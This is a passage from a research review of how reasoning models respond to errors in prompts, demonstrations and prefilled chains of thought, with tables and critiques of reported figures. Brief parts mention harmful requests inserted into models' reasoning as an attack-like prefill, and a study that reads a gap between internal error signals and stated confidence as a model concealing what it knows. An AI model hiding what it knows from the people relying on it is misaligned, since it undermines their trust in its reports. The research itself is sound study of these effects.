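| PRM800K | 29.9% | 29.3% | 30.4% |

Pairs without explanations beat correct solutions alone in 22 of 28 model-dataset combinations, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B rose from 91.8% to 93.3%, while Cohere's Command R fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. Command R also lost more than 7 points on ASDiv. More than 60% of the total gain came from two versions of the larger Command R+, whose GSM8K scores rose from 69.7% to 79.9% and from 75.6% to 86.3%.

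Most of that improvement may have little to do with errors. A pair is longer than a single solution, so Alazraki and colleagues also tested prompts with 14 correct solutions, which were about as long as those with eight pairs. With these prompts, the two versions of Command R+ scored 77.2% and 85.2% on GSM8K, nearly as high as with pairs. Averaged over the six models other than Llama 3, GSM8K accuracy was 68.1% with eight correct solutions, 71.6% with 14 and 72.0% with eight pairs. Across all seven models, pairs scored half a point lower than the 14 solutions on ASDiv and 2 points higher on PRM800K. Alazraki and colleagues report that pairs beat the 14 solutions in over 80% of comparisons, but most of those comparisons involve judging or correcting an existing answer rather than solving a new problem.

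A preliminary test on Command R+ gives better evidence that the errors themselves help. It compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution with two correct solutions to the same problem, much as Durkin's experiment with schoolchildren did. The model scored 81.1% with the mixed pairs against 76.9% with two correct solutions on GSM8K, 28.2% against 25.5% on PRM800K, and about the same with either on ASDiv. The test covered only one model, and its prompts differed slightly from those in the main experiment.

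Adding explanations made the pairs less useful in 24 of the 28 combinations, whereas students tend to learn more from an error when someone explains it. Some of the explanations were poor, which may be one reason. In one GSM8K demonstration, a box holds 50 doughnuts. Bill eats 2, a secretary takes 4, and coworkers take half of the rest, which leaves 22. The wrong solution has the coworkers take 25 and ends with 23. GPT-4's explanation correctly has them take half of 44, but it places the mistake in the line about the secretary. It also leaves out a second mistake, since 50 − 2 − 4 − 25 is 19, not 23.

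The models may also not have needed the explanations, since they could apparently work out much of what was wrong from the pairs of wrong and correct solutions. Alazraki and colleagues had models judge GSM8K answers and give reasons, and four annotators rated 300 of these reasons from 0 to 2. The reasons averaged 0.98 when the prompt contained pairs without explanations, 1.01 when it contained pairs with explanations, and 0.68 when it contained only correct solutions.

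### Earlier methods

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation followed by a wrong one. They made the wrong explanations by automatically shuffling the numbers, equations or names in the correct ones. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The correct explanation reaches 624 pages a year, while the shuffled one starts with 624 pages a week and ends with 12 a year.

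The pairs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2% to 79.0%, and they helped on all seven tests, by 4 to 16 points. But the baseline of correct rationales was weak, since it did worse on three of the tests than demonstrations with only an answer. Chia and colleagues also didn't compare the pairs with extra correct demonstrations, which accounted for much of the gain in Command R+.

They also compared different kinds of wrong explanation, including the ones about Leah's chocolates that Boshi Wang and colleagues had written. GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% on GSM8K when the wrong explanation in each pair used invalid but relevant reasoning, and 80.2% when it was about the length of Patricia's hair. A model is unlikely to confuse chocolates with hair, so the benefit can hardly come from learning to avoid that mistake. The contrast may instead clarify which features of the correct solution matter,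 or the repeated numbers and longer prompt may help.

LEAP, a method that Tianjun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses mistakes more indirectly. The model attempts some sample problems, compares its mistakes with the correct answers and writes general principles for avoiding them. The principles then go into the prompt for new problems. Both methods predate reasoning models, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but later work still uses both designs.

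### Marking the step or naming the error

An error label can be more specific than "wrong". Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, tested more specific labels on vision-language models, which read images as well as text. For each question about an image, GPT-5 wrote a chain of reasoning with exactly one mistake, and experts checked it. The mistake was of one of four types: misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, using the wrong outside knowledge, or reasoning badly. The models then answered 200 of these questions with different amounts of help. The table gives their accuracy on the question alone and the change from it, in percentage points, with each kind of help:

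| Model | Question alone | Wrong chain | Wrong chain, bad step marked | Wrong chain, error type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | +1.5 | +3.0 | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | +0.5 | +2.0 | +9.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 80.5% | +1.0 | +2.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.5% | +1.5 | +4.0 | +6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 |

With the wrong chain alone, each model answered one to three more questions correctly, which could easily be chance. Marking the wrong step added another three to five. Naming the error type helped much more, especially in the three strongest models, which scored 7 to 9 points higher than with the unmarked chain.

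That last gain can't come from ruling out the chain's answer, because marking a step as wrong already casts doubt on that answer. Knowing the type of error also helps the model decide what to do next. If it knows that the chain misread the image, perhaps taking 1.0 for 10, it can reread the numbers and keep the rest of the reasoning. Shi and colleagues didn't test a general label such as "this reasoning is wrong", so part of the gain from marking the step may come simply from telling the model that the chain contains an error.

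In practice, someone has to diagnose the error first, and models are not very good at this. When told that a chain contained one mistake, Gemini 3 Pro identified which of four types of error it was in 66.7% of cases, the best result of the 12 models tested. Random choice scored 23%, and human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Gemini correctly answered 85.5% of a sample of questions whose errors it had diagnosed, compared with 74.5% of a sample whose errors it had misdiagnosed. This supports the suspicion that models do well after rejecting a wrong draft partly because they tend to recognise errors in problems they can solve anyway.

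### Explanations that pass a test

*FLEx* is similar to LEAP, but people write the explanations and check that they work. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, describe three steps:

1. The model solves a set of training problems, and software groups its mistakes into clusters of similar ones.
2. A person explains one typical mistake from each cluster, and rewrites the explanation until the model gets that problem right after reading it.
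3. GPT-4o mini writes 50 summaries of these explanations. The method keeps the summary that changes the model's internal activations most nearly as the explanations themselves do.

The chosen summary, which averages about 160 tokens, goes at the start of the prompt for every new problem. It needs only 4 to 11 explanations, and the final prompt contains no wrong solution that the model could copy.

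The researchers tested 11 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, on CounterBench (counterfactual reasoning) and on ReasonIF, which measures whether a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. They also changed what went into the prompt. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a prompt that only asks for step-by-step reasoning:

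| What the prompt adds | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of verified explanations | +8.7 | +1.6 | +12.0 |
| The verified explanations in full | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary of unverified explanations | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

The paper gives 8.95 as the average of the first row, but the row's three figures average 7.4. The benefit was large on CounterBench and ReasonIF, where a model may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and small in mathematics. On GSM8K, a majority vote gained 3.6 points and a single correct solution to a similar problem gained 3.2, both more than the summary did.

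The unverified explanations did the most harm, which fits the suspicion that poor explanations held back the pairs in the experiment by Alazraki and colleagues. But GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified explanations and people wrote the verified ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The full explanations also lowered the GSM8K score, even though each had corrected the mistake it was written for, perhaps because details that help with one problem can distract from another.

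Examples of errors seem to help most when the model is about to make the same kind of error. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) have a vision-language model guess the answer to a question about an image. They then look for earlier questions where the model's wrong answer resembled this guess, and add these to the prompt with the right answers and a note that they are tricky. If the model guesses "fox sparrow", for example, the prompt might include a question where the model mistook a song sparrow for a fox sparrow.

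On a test of general knowledge about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2% with ordinary correct examples, 42.9% when the prompt also included randomly chosen past mistakes, and 47.8% when it included matching mistakes instead. On bird identification, the matching mistakes added only 1.4 points. Alazraki and colleagues used the first wrong solutions they had collected from other models, without matching them to the model being tested or to the test problem, so they may have underestimated how much well-chosen pairs can help.

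### Why labelled drafts can still mislead

A label can reduce the harm from a wrong draft without removing it. These are averages for the six models that Cheng and colleagues tested with labelled drafts:

| Task | No draft | Unlabelled wrong draft | Labelled wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions | 57.1% | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| GPQA | 54.8% | 33.1% | 47.4% |
| MMLU-Redux | 63.7% | 31.6% | 69.3% |
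| CRUXEval | 69.1% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Game of 24 | 77.6% | 46.3% | 65.0% |

In every row, the label helped on average, and on GPQA and the Game of 24 it recovered at least 60% of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues still describe labels as insufficient, because accuracy usually remained below its level with no draft. Alazraki and colleagues call their pairs successful because the pairs outperformed correct demonstrations, but they did not test a prompt with no demonstrations. Correct demonstrations can lower a reasoning model's accuracy, so a pair could outperform a correct demonstration and still be worse than no demonstration.

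The labelled prompt also kept the instruction to check the draft, which had caused much of GPT-OSS-20B's loss with unlabelled drafts in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a label without the instruction, so their results don't show how much a labelled draft harms a model that is free to ignore it. Alazraki and colleagues told a model to apply what it had learned to a new problem, but didn't ask it to examine the wrong solutions.

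Even so, the two kinds of experiment differ in other ways that could matter. For example, pairs contain a correct solution, which could help because a model told only that 75 is wrong might replace it with another wrong answer. But a correct solution isn't always necessary, since the models in the experiment by Shi and colleagues improved when given a wrong chain with its mistake marked and no correct solution. None of these experiments tested a labelled wrong demonstration by itself, so we don't know how much the correct half of a pair contributes.

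Another difference is that a flawed demonstration solves a different problem, so the model can't reuse its answer or most of its steps, whereas it can reuse nearly everything in a draft. Verma's coding experiment supports this explanation, because a model's own failed program lowered its success on retries while programs for other tasks did not. But those other programs were also correct, so the effect could have come from the errors rather than the shared task. However, the wrong chains that Shi and colleagues used were about the same question, and they did no harm. Those chains were short, averaging 95 words across the benchmark, and contained a single planted mistake, and the models could answer most of the questions anyway, whereas Cheng and colleagues used full solutions from strong models to problems that those models often failed.

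Pairs of wrong and correct solutions to other problems can also help a model correct a wrong solution to the current one. In another test by Alazraki and colleagues, the model was told that an answer to a GSM8K problem was wrong and had to correct it. The average success rate was 45.6% after correct demonstrations, 52.0% after pairs with explanations and 54.8% after pairs without them. The model may have learned from the pairs how to turn a wrong solution into a right one. The test did not have the model solve the same problems from scratch, so seeing the wrong answers may still have lowered its success rate.

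Differences in ability explain less. On GSM8K, pairs raised the score of the weakest model that Alazraki and colleagues tested, Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express, from 29.7% to 34.7%, but lowered that of the much more capable Command R. In mathematics, the label lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B but not that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. However, stronger models made better use of a precise diagnosis in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, and the summaries in *FLEx* tended to remove a larger share of the errors in larger models. So ability may determine how much a model gains from good information about an error, but it doesn't reliably protect the model from the error.

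The most plausible explanation therefore combines three causes. A draft contains more that the model can reuse, a general label doesn't show where the mistake is, and an instruction to check makes the model spend effort on the wrong solution. An experimenter could separate these causes by using the same labelled error in every prompt and varying whether it came from the test problem or another one. Half of the prompts would also include a correct solution to a third problem, which wouldn't give the answer away. The experimenter would need to run each version with and without the instruction to check, and also run a prompt with no examples for comparison.

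### Wording, position and order

*LC-ICL* (You, Yan and Zhao, 2026) provides the most direct test of how to word a label, though on a different task. Llama models extracted names and relationships from sentences, such as the fact that a person founded a company. The prompts contained correct examples and a past mistake, with its right answer and a short label such as "Correct entities, incorrect relation". The paper compared this label with a one-sentence explanation of the same mistake, and with the label plus its definition.

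The short label usually did best. The tests used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses correct items or adds wrong ones. The label scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than the explanation on three tests of finding names, and 7.6 to 12.2 points higher on three of the five tests of finding relationships. The explanation scored 2.6 points higher on a set of medical texts with only one kind of relationship, where there is less for a list of error types to distinguish. Adding definitions to the labels lowered F1 by more than 4 points on average in the tests of finding names.

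These results agree with Shi and colleagues' finding that naming the type of error helped, and with Alazraki and colleagues' finding that longer explanations did not. But a language model wrote the explanations here too, so they may have been worse as well as longer. Short categories may also work better for extracting names than for mathematics, where a model given the label "calculation error" must still find the wrong line.

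There is less evidence on where to put the label. Cheng and colleagues put theirs both before and after the draft, along with a warning, so they can't separate the effects of position, repetition and the warning. Position could matter because a language model reads from left to right. A label placed first can affect how the model processes every step of the wrong solution, while a label placed last can affect only what follows it, including the model's own answer.

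It is also unclear which solution in a pair should come first. Chia and colleagues put the correct solution first, and Alazraki and colleagues put the wrong one first. Both reported gains, but their models and errors differed too much to show which order works better. A fair test would present the same pairs with the solutions in both orders. It would also have to vary which pair came last, because the solution nearest the new problem may have more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

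## Errors inserted into the model's own reasoning

A reasoning model can also go wrong partway through its own chain of thought. Experimenters study this with prefills, where they write the start of the model's reasoning and have the model continue it. For example, they might start a solution to 47 + 38 that drops the carry. Models usually recover from one wrong step in otherwise good reasoning, but they often fail when the reasoning starts badly.

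### The model's own words or someone else's

A model processes a prefilled step exactly as it processes one it generated, so only the wording can show that someone else wrote it. When the same step appears in a user's message, the format shows where it came from. Tsui found that models have a blind spot for their own errors, and that those without reasoning training write more correction markers, such as "wait" or "but", in response to a user's errors than to their own. They wrote 179.5% more on school word problems and 73.6% more on competition problems.

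The missing markers seem to matter. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding "Wait" after the model's own error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. That would reduce it from 64.5% to about 7%, so most of these models could find the error when prompted.

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new turn helps when the faulty reasoning stays in the model's own words. They cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at ten points and had the model continue from each point 16 times. In the attempts they show, early cuts often led to a right answer, but the success rate dropped sharply after a certain point and stayed low. Adding "Wait", an instruction to solve the problem another way, or the word "turtle" at the cut made little difference. Putting the same text in a new user turn worked much better,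 which suggests that part of Tsui's blind spot comes from the lack of a new turn.

Their full method predicts which attempts are wrong, picks where to cut each one, and adds a user turn with the words "Resolve this concisely." It raised average accuracy across four models and six mathematics tests from 37.1% to 55.3%. But some of the original attempts had failed because they ran out of tokens, and an instruction to be concise helps with this whether or not the reasoning contains an error. When the researchers doubled the token limit, the method's lead over its best competitor shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

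### Detecting a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang and colleagues used the same unhelpful thoughts in two tests. In the detection test, a model was given a question and a thought and had to identify, for example, whether the thought solved that question or a different one. In the recovery test, they prefilled the model's reasoning with the thought, and the model had to answer the question. The main models were five versions of R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the 2,064 questions covered mathematics, science and coding.

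| Thought | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rambling | The easiest to detect | Some loss of accuracy |
| Solution to an unrelated question | Almost perfect in large models | Severe loss, even from the first tenth of the solution |
| Solution to a slightly altered question | Good, but less reliable | Severe loss from the full solution, less from its first tenth |
| Faulty solution to the right question | Poor in every model | Severe loss |

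Without a prefill, every model averaged more than 70%. In the worst case, a prefill removed 92% of a model's accuracy.

The unrelated solutions give the clearest evidence that detection is not enough, because the large models almost always recognised them and still followed them. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a model doesn't always regain its accuracy after correctly judging a failed draft. The results for faulty solutions are harder to interpret, since the models may have failed to recover only because they didn't notice the error. In the detection test, the models were also told not to solve the question themselves, which ruled out the most obvious way to check an answer.

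Larger models were better at detection but worse at recovering from the opening of an unrelated solution. When given the first tenth of such a solution, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed the same tendency. Yang and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to continue the line of thought they were given. Similarly, larger versions of Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples.

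The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model after these short unrelated openings. In 16 of the successes, the model recognized during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its final response, and in five it guessed correctly. In 28 of the failures, it continued the unrelated thought. In 29 of the failures, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but it reconsidered a detail of the wrong problem. Frequent use of "wait" and "let me check" in a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model has checked whether it is working on the right problem.

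Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the prefill raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after faulty solutions and full solutions to altered questions, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

The position of a misleading text can change which model resists it best. Yang and colleagues also inserted harmful requests into the models' reasoning about harmless questions, and the smallest model in each family gave the fewest harmful answers. When the requests were in the user's message instead, larger R1-Distill models were more resistant.

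### One bad step in a good chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model in the study had solved. They cut each model's own correct chain of thought after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue eight times.

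The table shows how much each change lengthened the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The last column shows how much adding the word "Wait" after a change at the 10% mark improved recovery on the logic problems, averaged over nine models.

| Change to the chain | Change in length | Gain from "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | +1% | +1 point |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −62% | +3 points |
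| Random characters in the last step | +6% | +2 points |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +54% | +3 points |
| Wrong step | +10% | +1 point |
| False mathematical fact | +15% | +1 point |
| Opening sentence about an unrelated topic | +22% | +21 points |

Recovery was close to perfect in most cases but weaker after early changes and in the smallest model. When the researchers inserted one wrong step 30% of the way through the reasoning on logic problems, QwQ-32B answered correctly 99.8% of the time, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 94.2% and the 1.5B version 63.4%. When they inserted five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, accuracy fell to 99.1%, 84.9% and 45.6%.

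The models often expressed doubt right after a change. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected the claim and went back to the problem statement. On average, 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

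Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. It also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. The paraphrase result is imperfect evidence for this, because paraphrasing altered all the reasoning up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step. Some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 classified 7% of the mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones as not equivalent to the original.

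### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models struggle to recover, while von Recum and colleagues found that they nearly always do. Both tested R1-Distill models with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. The errors and the problems were very different, however:

| | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues |
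|---|---|---|
| Position | At the start, before any reasoning by the model | After at least about a tenth of the model's own correct reasoning |
| Extent | Up to a complete chain with a final answer | Usually one step |
| Problems | Whole test sets, or for faulty solutions the questions that a 1.5B model had got wrong at least once | Only problems that all the models had solved |
| Measure | Average accuracy | Share of problems with at least five of eight attempts correct |

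A model can check a wrong step against an equation it has already set up correctly, but when its reasoning opens with a complete faulty solution, it can check that solution only against the question. It must also reject an answer that looks final. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the prefills used by Yang and colleagues contain none of the model's own reasoning and are more like an attack than an ordinary mistake.

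The measure also makes recovery look somewhat better in the newer study. A model that recovers in 70% of its attempts at each problem will recover in at least five out of eight attempts on about 81% of the problems.

The studies agree more closely where their conditions overlap. In the logic problems, "Wait" improved recovery from an early unrelated sentence by an average of 20.5 points, so recovery without it averaged at most 79.5%. That sentence was particularly disruptive for EXAONE-Deep-32B, which belongs to one of the families where Yang and colleagues found that larger models did worse. In both studies, models seem to find it hard to abandon an unrelated line of thought near the start, but usually easy to reject a single wrong step.

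Recovery depends more on the ability of the model that continues the chain than on which model wrote it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued a disturbed chain from the 1.5B model, while the 1.5B model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued one from QwQ-32B.

### Signals of error inside the model

A model might register an error without mentioning it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such a signal in solutions where the models had made their own mistakes. They recorded the activity inside a model at the last token of each solution and trained a probe, a simple classifier that weights and adds up those numbers:

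error score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the activity, w and b are learned from 100 mathematics problems, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes for the other four models tested on new problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

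The models' stated confidence was much less informative. Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.67. A probe using only the model's activity after the first step scored 0.79, while a classifier using the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it knows. But the text classifier only weighted word frequencies, so a careful reader might find errors that it missed.

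The signal may also reflect the difficulty of the problem, which a model could detect before making any mistake. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts got higher error scores on average for Qwen2.5-3B (0.48 against 0.28), but the difference was much smaller for the 14B version (0.50 against 0.45). For a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, correct attempts scored higher on average, though only 14 problems had both kinds of attempt.

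The researchers tried to use the signal for repair in four ways, and none worked well:

1. They subtracted the "error" direction from the model's activity as it wrote. Accuracy rose by 4 points at most, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points in the 3B model.
2. They generated 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model scored 62% this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was correct for 88% of the problems.
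3. They had the model revise its solution. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the solutions known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
4. They blended activity from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because the output became incoherent.

Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can show a fever but can't cure it. The second test suggests a simpler problem, which is that the probe's high AUROC probably comes in large part from telling hard problems from easy ones. A probe that could tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem 95% of the time should have easily beaten a majority vote. The fourth test is weak evidence about causes, because inserting activity from a different text could disrupt a model regardless of what the signal does.

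### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a signal that did affect recovery. They inserted errors instead of using natural ones. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The prefill contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left and ended its reasoning with $20. In the response that followed, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18.

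When an error was inserted into their reasoning, three R1-Distill models often reached a wrong conclusion in that reasoning but still gave the right answer. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases on the word problems in GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the models corrected the error during their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. So a wrong chain of thought is poor evidence that the final answer is wrong, at least after an inserted error.

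Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, but the model may have redone the calculation when it wrote its response. They rewrote the problems with new numbers and names to rule out memorised answers, and the R1 models still recovered in 69% to 72% of cases. They also removed the question to test whether the models were ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem afresh, and the recovery rate fell to between 41% and 67%. However, the faulty reasoning still contains the 16 eggs, the 3 for breakfast, the 4 for baking and the $2 price, so a model can redo the calculation without the question.

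Another of their tests supports the simpler explanation. When they ended the reasoning immediately after the slip, Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 80.5% of the time, and the R1 models did so 67% to 80% of the time. Starting the response may interrupt the faulty line of thought, as the new user turn did in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues. In nine of the 30 successes that Yang and colleagues examined, the model also recovered when it began its response.

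Phan and colleagues computed what they call a critique vector by taking the average activity in responses that had corrected an error and subtracting the average activity in ordinary correct responses. The logit lens linked this vector to words such as "Wait", "however" and "Nope". On GSM8K with errors inserted into the reasoning, adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activity raised accuracy from 77% to almost 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

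This need not contradict Yuan and colleagues, because the two signals are different. Their probe separates solutions that succeed from those that fail, while the critique vector comes from responses in which the model has just overruled its reasoning. The errors differ too. A model can still add 3 and 4 when 3 + 4 = 6 has been inserted into its reasoning, but when it makes a mistake of its own, it may be unable to do that step correctly.

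Results on natural errors fit this explanation. When the models' own reasoning on GSM8K ended in a wrong answer, the response corrected it only 5% to 11% of the time. (The paper's figures are below 2% because they are shares of all problems, including those with correct reasoning.) The critique vector also did little for ordinary problems, changing MATH-500 scores by between −0.2 and +1.4 points and 2024 AIME scores by at most one problem. In both studies, then, changing a model's internal activity did little to repair its natural errors.

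### Training on flawed beginnings

Training might teach a model to recover without any intervention. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 500 competition problems. They prefilled Qwen3-4B's reasoning with one flawed step and rewarded the model only if its final answer was correct. The flaw was either a calculation error, such as a changed sign, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. In one test problem, the prefill gives each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n ÷ (n − 2) degrees, which would make the angles of a heptagon 252°. The correct formula is 180(n − 2) ÷ n, which gives about 129°.

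They tested each version of the model on 100 problems from MATH-500, with and without a flawed step:

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

A model trained on both kinds of error solved 24% of the problems with a flawed step, compared with 19% after ordinary training, and accuracy on ordinary problems was the same for both. Amjith and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes a model more likely to continue from whatever it is given, and that practice with flawed steps counteracts this. However, the 1-point drop after ordinary training is a difference of one problem, so it is not evidence that such training does harm.

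Even the 5-point gain amounts to only five of the 100 problems. The standard error of each score is about 4 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't draw strong conclusions. It is even less certain that reasoning errors teach more than calculation errors, since the two versions differed by only two problems. If they do, it may be because the model has to judge whether a rule applies and can't just redo a sum.

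The gain, if real, is small compared with the damage. A flawed step still lowered the score of the model trained on both kinds of error by 17 points, compared with 22 points after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues obtained gains of 15 to 20 points by training models with synthetic wrong answers in conversations, but a model can reject a bare answer without repairing a line of reasoning. Amjith and colleagues also trained for only 150 steps and limited each solution to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to go back and start again. A repeat of the experiment would need roughly 1,000 test problems to reliably detect a true improvement from 19% to 24%.
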